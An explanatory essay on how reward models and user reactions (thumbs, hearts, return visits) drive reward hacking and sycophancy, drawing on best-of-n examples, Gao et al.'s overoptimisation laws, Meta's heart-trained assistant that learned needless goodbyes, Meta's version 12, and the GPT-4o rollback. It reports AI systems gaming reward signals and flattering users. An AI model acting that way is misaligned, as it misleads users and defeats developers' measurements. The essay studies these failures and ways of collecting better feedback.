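A reward model with a small bias can be a good guide to the answers that a chatbot already writes. Training then moves the chatbot towards high-scoring answers that it used to write rarely, and the score may be a poor guide to those. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

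| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the chatbot writes it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious appeal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Score (60% acceptability, 40% appeal) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The least acceptable answer has the highest score. An engineer who checked a sample of the chatbot's ordinary output would probably still trust the score, because the correlation between score and acceptability there is about 0.88.

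Suppose the software now draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. The average results are:

| Answers drawn | Score | Acceptability | Chance of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 | 73% |

Drawing four answers and selecting the one with the highest reward model score helps the user, because answer 2 is rarely selected. Drawing 64 usually produces answer 3, which is then selected, leaving the user worse off than with no selection at all. The selected answer's score still rises as more answers are drawn. Raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

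Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from an idealised formula for the trained chatbot:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(strength × score)

The strength is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The flattering answer won 54.5% of the votes and so scored 0.18 higher than its rival. If the chatbot flatters in 20% of its answers before training, the formula gives 23% afterwards at a strength of 1, 60% at 10 and 90% at 20. A slight majority among raters can therefore make flattery the chatbot's usual response.

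The effect can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues had a language model answer factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, writing 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The formula also implies that training changes little if the chatbot almost never agrees with false claims before training.

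### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the classic measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a chatbot against them. The chatbot's scores from the smaller models kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

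They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − c d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − c ln d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the chatbot is worse than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

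Simple random error would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. If the true values and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement on average. For the gold score to fall, the errors must have a less regular distribution or depend on the answers, as in the three-answer example.

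Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their law says that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings little and risks reward hacking. More data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The law fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons very well, although for the smallest reward models a gain proportional to log M fitted about equally well.

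Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used a gold model whose scores were correct by definition. Their curves therefore show how far a chatbot's answers can drift from what raters would choose, but not how far those choices differ from what the raters endorse. If raters favoured flattery, a reward model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would pass this test, and a chatbot trained with it would flatter people.

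### Can a richer model separate the motives?

A statistician might blame the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats all raters alike. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, a 2025 paper on a dataset of mental healthcare questions, adds a slope and an offset for each clinician who rated the answers, to allow for some being stricter than others. With these terms, the model always ranked the answer that the question's author preferred among the top three of five, while the ordinary model sometimes ranked it last.

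Such models need several ratings from each person and a record of who gave each one. Software could then pick out the 30% of raters who always choose flattery, because their choices do not depend on accuracy, but it could not determine which group to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing every score and every rater's trustworthiness together fits the choices equally well. Engineers therefore have to assume that most raters are reliable, or include some questions with known answers. If all raters favour flattery to the same degree, comparing them does not reveal the bias, and the model counts flattery as part of an answer's quality.

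Experiments can separate some of the terms. Suppose A wins 70% of the votes when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, or log-odds of 0.85 and 0. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer is on the left, A's content contributes the average, 0.42, and being on the left adds another 0.42. Votes from only one layout could not separate these two effects. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that biased users can look exactly like unbiased users in a different setting until someone intervenes.

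Disagreement needs other data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between three explanations for a 50–50 vote, but that two extra questions can:

| Explanation | People who change their answer when asked again | People who decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two answers | 50% | 0% |
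| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

The right response differs in each case. Engineers could average the answers of people who waver, give each of the two groups with firm preferences a different answer, and stop asking people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and it assumes that people do not remember their first answer and repeat it.

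Other data can help measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes asking whether an answer meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one. Under that paper's assumptions, these labels make it possible to estimate both the average value of an answer and how much opinions of it vary. Response times may help too. In a dataset that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, and a rater may answer quickly because they missed the problem.

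Correcting for length, as Arena does, also requires an assumption about how much of length's effect is legitimate. Even with every kind of data described here, a rater who sincerely and consistently enjoys flattery would look like someone with a genuine preference, and someone would have to ask separately whether the rater would stand by that preference on reflection.

### What an average can support

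If users give a thumbs-up to 2% of answers, we can't conclude that the other 98% disappointed them. If 80% of all ratings are positive, the share of satisfied users could still be much higher or lower, because the ratings come only from people who chose to rate.

If 60% of a random sample of raters choose A over B, we can expect about 60% of similar people to choose A when they see the same pair with the same layout and instructions. The vote does not show that A is good, or that people benefit from it on average. A 90% vote does not show a large difference in quality either, because nearly everyone may notice the same trivial flaw in B.

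Companies often compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, which assigns users to them at random. Suppose that the thumbs-up rate is 2.0% with the old version of a chatbot and 2.2% with the new one. With enough users, the company can conclude that the new version caused the increase. But the rate is the share of satisfied users multiplied by the share of those users who tap the icon, assuming that only satisfied users tap it. All of these changes would produce the same result:

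| | Satisfied users | Share of them who tap | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| New version, if more users are satisfied | 66% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| New version, if satisfied users tap more | 60% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| New version, if fewer users are satisfied | 50% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The company can conclude that more users are satisfied only if it has reason to think the new version did not change people's willingness to tap. That is plausible if the only change was to correct currency conversion errors, but much less so if the chatbot now ends each answer by thanking the user for a wonderful question.

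## Thumbs-up, hearts and continued chats as rewards

Meta has run this kind of A/B test on its assistant, Meta AI, using hearts instead of thumbs-ups. Han and colleagues at Meta trained the assistant to earn more hearts, then counted how many hearts real users gave it.

Han and colleagues wanted an alternative to paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers. They thought these annotators' choices reflect what researchers think users should want. A person who asks for a wedding toast for their sister knows better than any annotator whether the result suits her. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a signal from users that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with whether people kept using the assistant. They chose hearts, although these are rare and mostly appear in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

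### Training an assistant to earn hearts

The researchers trained their user signal model on single answers, each with up to ten turns of conversation, rather than on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. To check whether this mattered, they took a dataset of annotators' pairwise choices, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This is weaker evidence for hearts, because annotators had judged every answer in the dataset, whereas most messages without a heart come from users who gave no judgement.

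Next they trained three versions of the assistant. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four answers, and the software adjusted it towards the one with the highest score. This went on for roughly 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. All three versions also learned from a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. Only the weight on hearts differed:

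| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from users. Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this increase and just under 1% to 19% for the 9.7% increase. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent. If a few users give many hearts each, the real uncertainty is greater, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

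Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. Since σ(0.25) is about 0.56, roughly 56 in 100 annotators would prefer an answer from the first version, which ignored hearts, even though users gave more hearts to the last.

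Safety declined slightly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The assistant's answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

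### Goodbyes

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the assistant learned to say goodbye to people who were not leaving. In one example it answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting, and in another it said goodbye each time a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

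The word "bye" can explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If it doubles the chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72% would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. Researchers could spot the goodbyes because they were absurd, but a slightly too encouraging reply looks normal. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading samples of the assistant's replies is a poor way to find subtler changes.

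### What a forecast of hearts measures

Before training the assistant, Han and colleagues tested their user signal model on ten earlier versions. They compared the model's average score for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts with how the number of hearts changed when Meta tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. Meta can therefore estimate, before any user sees a new version, whether it will get more hearts.

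The forecasts were also fairly accurate for the versions trained on hearts. Their average scores from the user signal model were 18% and 33% above the baseline, and the actual increases in hearts, 9.7% and 28%, were within the margin of error. Better prediction would not have stopped the assistant from saying goodbye for no reason, because people do give hearts to friendly goodbyes.

The model was also good at predicting hearts on individual messages, scoring a message that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. But the two messages usually came from different conversations, so the model could succeed by detecting that one user had just said thank you. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

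### Hearts and coming back

Part of the case for hearts was their relationship with retention. Han and colleagues estimated how the odds that a user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day varied with that first day's reactions:

| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

An 8% increase in the odds of staying would raise a 30% retention rate to 31.6%. The analysis accounts for how many prompts each user sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it does not show that hearts, or the answers that earn them, make people return. Someone who arrives already excited about AI may give more hearts and also come back more often.

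Even if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, the effect would be tiny. Assuming that the signal is the share of messages with a heart, a 10-point increase is 100 times the usual share of 0.1%. The most successful version raised that share by 0.028 points, which would increase the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%. The A/B test measured hearts, not retention, so it does not show whether the friendlier assistant kept more users.

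### Four biases in user reactions

Another team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, had similar problems with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict continued chats, hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and written feedback. Continued chats and thumbs-ups were the most reliable signals. Models that predicted these two signals largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of which versions of the characters were better.

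Despite this agreement, the team found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning:

| Bias | What users do | What the model learns to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | React to the final answer, but not to the clarifying question that led to it | Long answers instead of questions |
| Goodbyes | Give a thumbs-up as the chat ends | Thanks, flattery and "have a good night" |
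| Uneven ratios between tasks | Give a different mix of thumbs-up and thumbs-down in, say, romantic role-play and image generation | Signs of the task, whatever the quality of the answer |
| Earlier mood | React to how the whole conversation has gone | Signs that the user was already happy |

Suppose someone asks for help planning a children's party, and the assistant first asks how old the guests are. The question makes the eventual plan much better but earns no thumbs-up. A model that scores one message at a time will give a higher score to a long, immediate plan based on guessed ages.

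Delayed feedback and goodbyes do more harm than uneven ratios and earlier mood, because they affect which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The other two biases mostly affect comparisons between conversations, but they still make the model look more accurate than it is, because it can predict many reactions without evaluating the answer's quality.

Nie and colleagues used predictions of continued chats and thumbs-ups only for ranking. Their software generates several answers to a prompt and picks the best one as a training example, using the predicted reactions as additional scores. The team uses annotators' preferences for reinforcement learning instead. Ranking does less damage because it can only select answers that the models already write, and the team ranks answers again for each new version. Ranking is not always safe, however. Han and colleagues also selected the best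 of four answers, but over thousands of training steps, and their assistant still learned to say goodbye.

A bias can also enter training without being rewarded. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so that the reward model could not favour them. Answers still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the characters copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

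### Version 12

Version 12 of Meta's characters shows that annotators' preferences can also mislead. To compare versions before release, the team calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's. In conversations from the public product, the reward model trained on annotators' choices scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. In conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%.

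Meta then tested version 12 on users for a week. The measure of how regularly people engaged rose by 0.05%, but engagement depth, meaning how much they engaged if they engaged at all, fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large gap between the two sets of conversations as a warning.

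The team identified this failure because engagement fell. The project's stated goal was to increase engagement, so version 12 would have counted as a success if it had kept people chatting by flattering them. The previous version had also used many more emojis, but it raised engagement depth by 18.2%. The team reduced emoji use only after version 12, when heavy emoji use coincided with a drop in engagement.

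### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory of past chats and fresher data. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". It believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

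An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can cause a problem together. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on user feedback. Each of two changes shifts another 15% of the total weight to user feedback:

| | Weight on user feedback | Flattering answer's overall advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 15% | −0.63 |
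| After either change alone | 30% | −0.25 |
| After both | 45% | +0.13 |

If an engineer tested each change separately, the honest answer would still win. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave to thumbs ratings, and its account includes no comparison with an update trained without them, so we do not know whether the model would have become as sycophantic without those ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the positive user results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

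The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. Since the company had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, the tests were not an independent check. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and testing.

### Return visits

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate updates on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, but the company released it anyway.

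The reporters also write that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis is more definite than the one OpenAI published, but it is consistent with the company's statement that user feedback probably amplified the problem. Some of the sources were anonymous, and a diagnosis made within days may be too simple.

How often people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. A spokesperson told the reporters that returning shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable for many users, but HH, the version OpenAI soon withdrew, did better on both return visits and approval. A short A/B test also cannot show whether people would still have been returning to HH months later, or been glad they did.

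The March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

User reactions had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that training on user signals had greatly increased ChatGPT's daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. The method, which OpenAI called "local user preference optimization", used pairwise choices that ChatGPT collected from users millions of times a day. They also report that early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users evidently liked something about these versions that the tests did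 not measure, which could have been clearer explanations as well as flattery.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Company tests compare versions that differ in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated it in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

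In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral, and the other varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half talked to a model instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and half to one instructed to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

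The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on a seven-point scale, when the reply took their side:

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and said they were more likely to return to it. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in that message, compared with three-quarters of the others.

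The difference in rated quality was modest. From the third experiment's confidence interval, we can estimate that a random flattered participant would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. But training a model on such ratings can amplify this slight preference into a strong tendency to flatter.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, and none included a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The critical model in the third experiment had to condemn everyone's actions, even if they had done nothing wrong. Nobody independently judged who was right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to prefer the model that supported them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because a crowd had already judged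 the person to be at fault.

Participants' comments suggest that many did not realise they were being flattered. They called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as others said this of the critical one. The researchers explained the models' instructions only after collecting the ratings, so we do not know how many people would have kept their ratings had they known. Someone who rates an answer highly because it seems impartial might well withdraw that rating on learning that the model had been told to agree. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making sycophancy visible could change people's preferences, but they did not test this.

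Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers think training for immediate user satisfaction probably contributed to this, but their comparison does not show what caused it.

### The case for learning from users

Companies can still learn from user reactions despite these failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user may have noticed that the code does not run or that the chatbot misunderstood the question, errors that an annotator reading the same answer could miss. Users also know what they were trying to do, and they bring problems that researchers would not think to include in a test.

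A thumbs-down can penalize a correct answer that the user did not want to hear. The rating is most informative when the user can check the answer. Someone who has just run the code knows whether it works, but a user who asks whether a mole looks cancerous usually does not know whether the answer was right.

Individual annotators' choices about which answer is more engaging also seem to be very noisy, so replacing users with annotators would exchange some errors for others. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of answers for how engaging they were. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy stayed at 59.0% when they tested it against the choice of one random annotator for each pair.

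Some users may also sincerely want a warmer chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that people protested when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its newer model cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. A user who argues for keeping a model after a year of using it, knowing that critics call it sycophantic, has made a more considered judgment than someone who taps a heart. That judgment could still partly reflect dependence, and it comes from a small group who chose to keep using the model.

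### What Meta and OpenAI say about using reactions

Within days of the April 2025 update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It later said it would treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. The effect of the first promise depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. If it uses return visits, it could favour a model like HH again.

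OpenAI kept using reactions. In December 2025, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. Two months earlier, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had warned employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

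OpenAI's leaders told investors in 2026 that growth had picked up again and credited updates that made ChatGPT warmer and better at workplace tasks, according to The Information. Because warmth and workplace performance changed together, the growth does not show how much people valued the warmth.

Meta's two teams take different approaches. Han and colleagues still consider hearts a useful reward if engineers give them a low weight, and suggest trying retention or trust as signals in future. Nie and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2026, use predicted reactions only for ranking and call their use in reinforcement learning an open research question.

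## Collecting feedback that separates endorsement from other motives

A thumbs-up does not record why someone gave it, so a developer who wants to know has to collect other data too. Repeating a few questions takes little effort. Asking people weeks later whether they stand by an answer comes closer to measuring endorsement, but it is slow and many will not reply.

### Checks within a rating job

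Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving each rater a score for *temporal consistency*:

temporal consistency = repeated items on which the rater gave the same answer / all repeated items

They calculate similar fractions for reworded questions and for pairs of answers in swapped order.

It helps to use more than one of these checks. Here is how often four imaginary raters would choose the same answer again:

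| Rater | Same pair, same order | Same pair, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Has a settled preference | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the answer on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

If the answers didn't swap sides, a rater who always picks the left one would appear to have firm views. Rewording is meant to find preferences that people construct from the wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, slight changes of wording led about 13% of raters to give inconsistent scores. This check takes more work than the others because someone has to write the new versions and make sure they mean the same thing.

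Repeats are cheap because a sample is enough. Suppose a company has collected 10,000 comparisons and repeats 500 of them, chosen at random, which adds 5% to the cost. If raters give the same answer in 375 cases, the agreement rate is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.038

The rate for the whole dataset is therefore probably between 71% and 79%. The margin would be wider if a few raters had supplied most of the repeats.

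The same 500 repeats are much less informative about individual raters. If 50 raters each repeat ten comparisons, someone who picks at random has a 17% chance of matching at least seven of their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, as one use, multiplying each rater's influence on the reward model by a reliability score. With so few repeats per rater, those scores would partly reflect luck.

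A "no preference" button lets raters say they have no opinion the first time they see a pair. It also gives hurried raters a way to avoid reading, so the developer should include some pairs in which one answer is obviously wrong, such as gibberish. A rater who chooses "no preference" on those pairs is probably not paying attention. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "I can't judge" would preserve more information than a single "no preference" button.

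### Consistent use of another criterion

A rater who always picks the longer answer passes both checks in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about what they think words such as "helpful" mean, to find those who consistently apply another criterion.

They also suggest *differential item functioning*, a method from educational testing that looks for questions that work differently for different groups. Suppose that nurses and engineers give similar ratings to most medical answers, but nurses rate reassuring answers much higher. The two groups may mean different things by "helpful". The developer should then clarify the question before concluding that the groups want different chatbots.

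Developers can also plant pairs in which the worse answer wins on a criterion they suspect raters are using. To test for length, for example, they can pair a short correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake. Raters who keep choosing the long answer either value length too much or cannot spot the mistake. Planted pairs take little work to make, but they can test only for biases that the developer has thought of.

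### Asking about accuracy first

A developer could ask raters whether each answer contains an error before asking which one they prefer. The evidence for this order comes from research on news sharing, where accuracy prompts made people somewhat more discerning. The effect may be smaller for paid raters of AI output because their instructions often mention accuracy already. Prompts also worked best on headlines that people could recognise as implausible, and a rater may not know whether a chatbot has got the tax rules right.

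The wording of the accuracy question matters too. For *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues asked Twitter users whether potentially misleading tweets were accurate and whether they agreed with a summary of each tweet's main claim. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.45, and it fell to 0.29 among people who had seen a correction. The researchers suspect that some people call a tweet accurate because it expresses a larger truth, even when they reject its factual claim. Asking about a particular claim, such as whether the deadline for a refund is 30 days, is therefore safer than asking about accuracy in general.

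### Asking for reasons

Raters of AI output can give unreliable explanations for their choices. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, the answer people had chosen was swapped for one they had rejected, and they usually justified the rejected answer without reporting the swap. But they gave their reasons after choosing, so the experiment does not show whether asking for reasons beforehand would improve their choices.

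Raters could instead mark the sentence that decided their choice. A developer can check whether that sentence is correct, which is harder to do with a general remark that an answer was clear and informative. Marking it takes more of the rater's time, and raters may still mark a sentence that had little influence on them.

### Asking again later

Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter appealing a parking fine can immediately judge whether the letter sounds convincing. A month later, they also know whether it worked. If they still approve of the letter then, their approval is better evidence of endorsement because they now know the result.

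The memory study described earlier asked people to judge pairs of AI answers again after three days. They had learned nothing about the consequences in between, so the study measured their consistency rather than their judgment in hindsight. Some social media platforms come closer to measuring hindsight. Cunningham and colleagues report that these platforms ask users about their last session when the next one begins. This gives users time to regret a session, but it leaves out anyone who regretted it enough not to come back.

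When users are asked later how a response worked out, their answers depend partly on luck. A poor letter to a council may succeed because the council missed a deadline, and a good one may fail. These follow-up questions are most useful when many people have received similar advice, so that luck averages out. They are of little use for a poem or a casual chat, which may have no consequences to ask about.

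### Treating behaviour as evidence of hidden value

Developers can also estimate value from behaviour they already record. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable that influences behaviour. In their model, V is 1 if a user values an item and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate P(V = 1 | b), the probability that the user values the item given their behaviour b.

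The estimate depends on an *anchor*, a behaviour whose meaning the designer assumes. For Twitter notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They rejected favourites because people also favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, much as Meta's users gave hearts when saying goodbye.

Let A be 1 if the user presses "See less often". By the rules of probability,

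P(A = 1 | b) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) × P(V = 1 | b) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) × P(V = 0 | b)

The assumption about the anchor makes the first product zero. Rearranging then gives

P(V = 1 | b) = 1 − P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | b, V = 0)

Suppose users press the button on 1% of all notifications. The researchers assume that users value half of all notifications, so users must press it on 2% of those they do not value. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet, the formula implies that they value 1 − 0.1/2, or 95%, of these.

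This calculation assumes that people who do not value a notification are equally likely to press "See less often" whatever else they do. Clicking breaks this assumption, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. If they press the button on 1.5% of the notifications they click on, the formula gives a value of 25%, which makes clicking look like a sign of dislike.

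The researchers ran into this problem and added a link from clicking and opening to the anchor:

| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |
| Favourite | 67% | 95% |
| Retweet | 72% | 96% |
| Staying on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

To estimate how clicking depends on value, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued notifications is then 7%, so the rate for valued ones must be 13% to bring the average for chosen notifications to 10%. Valued notifications would therefore account for 65% of the clicks on chosen notifications. If users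 had valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would give 75%. The researchers call this part of the method a rough estimate that needs care.

Unlike a weighted sum of clicks and likes, the model can account for combinations of behaviour. A long stay in the app is good evidence of value if the user opened the notification from their phone's home screen (91%), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app (64%).

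The anchor also determines what "value" means, which here is roughly that the user would not ask for less of the same. Someone who looks at an infuriating tweet for half a minute without pressing the button counts as very likely to value it. The researchers checked whether the estimates were in a plausible order, but did not compare them with what users said they valued. A chatbot company could get closer to endorsement with a different anchor, such as a user's report that the chatbot's code did not run.

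### Surveys and quality ratings

Many platforms ask users directly whether a post was worth their time. They usually survey a random sample, which avoids relying on the few users who like pressing feedback buttons, although people can still ignore the survey. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), it is reasonable to extrapolate from those who answer to other users. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues were using such surveys in this way.

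These predictions are not very accurate for single posts. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both are normally distributed, then when two posts are compared, the one with the higher prediction would get the better answer only about 56% of the time. Small advantages can still add up over many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

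Survey answers also depend on wording. Workshop participants had found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Users rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which may be why YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

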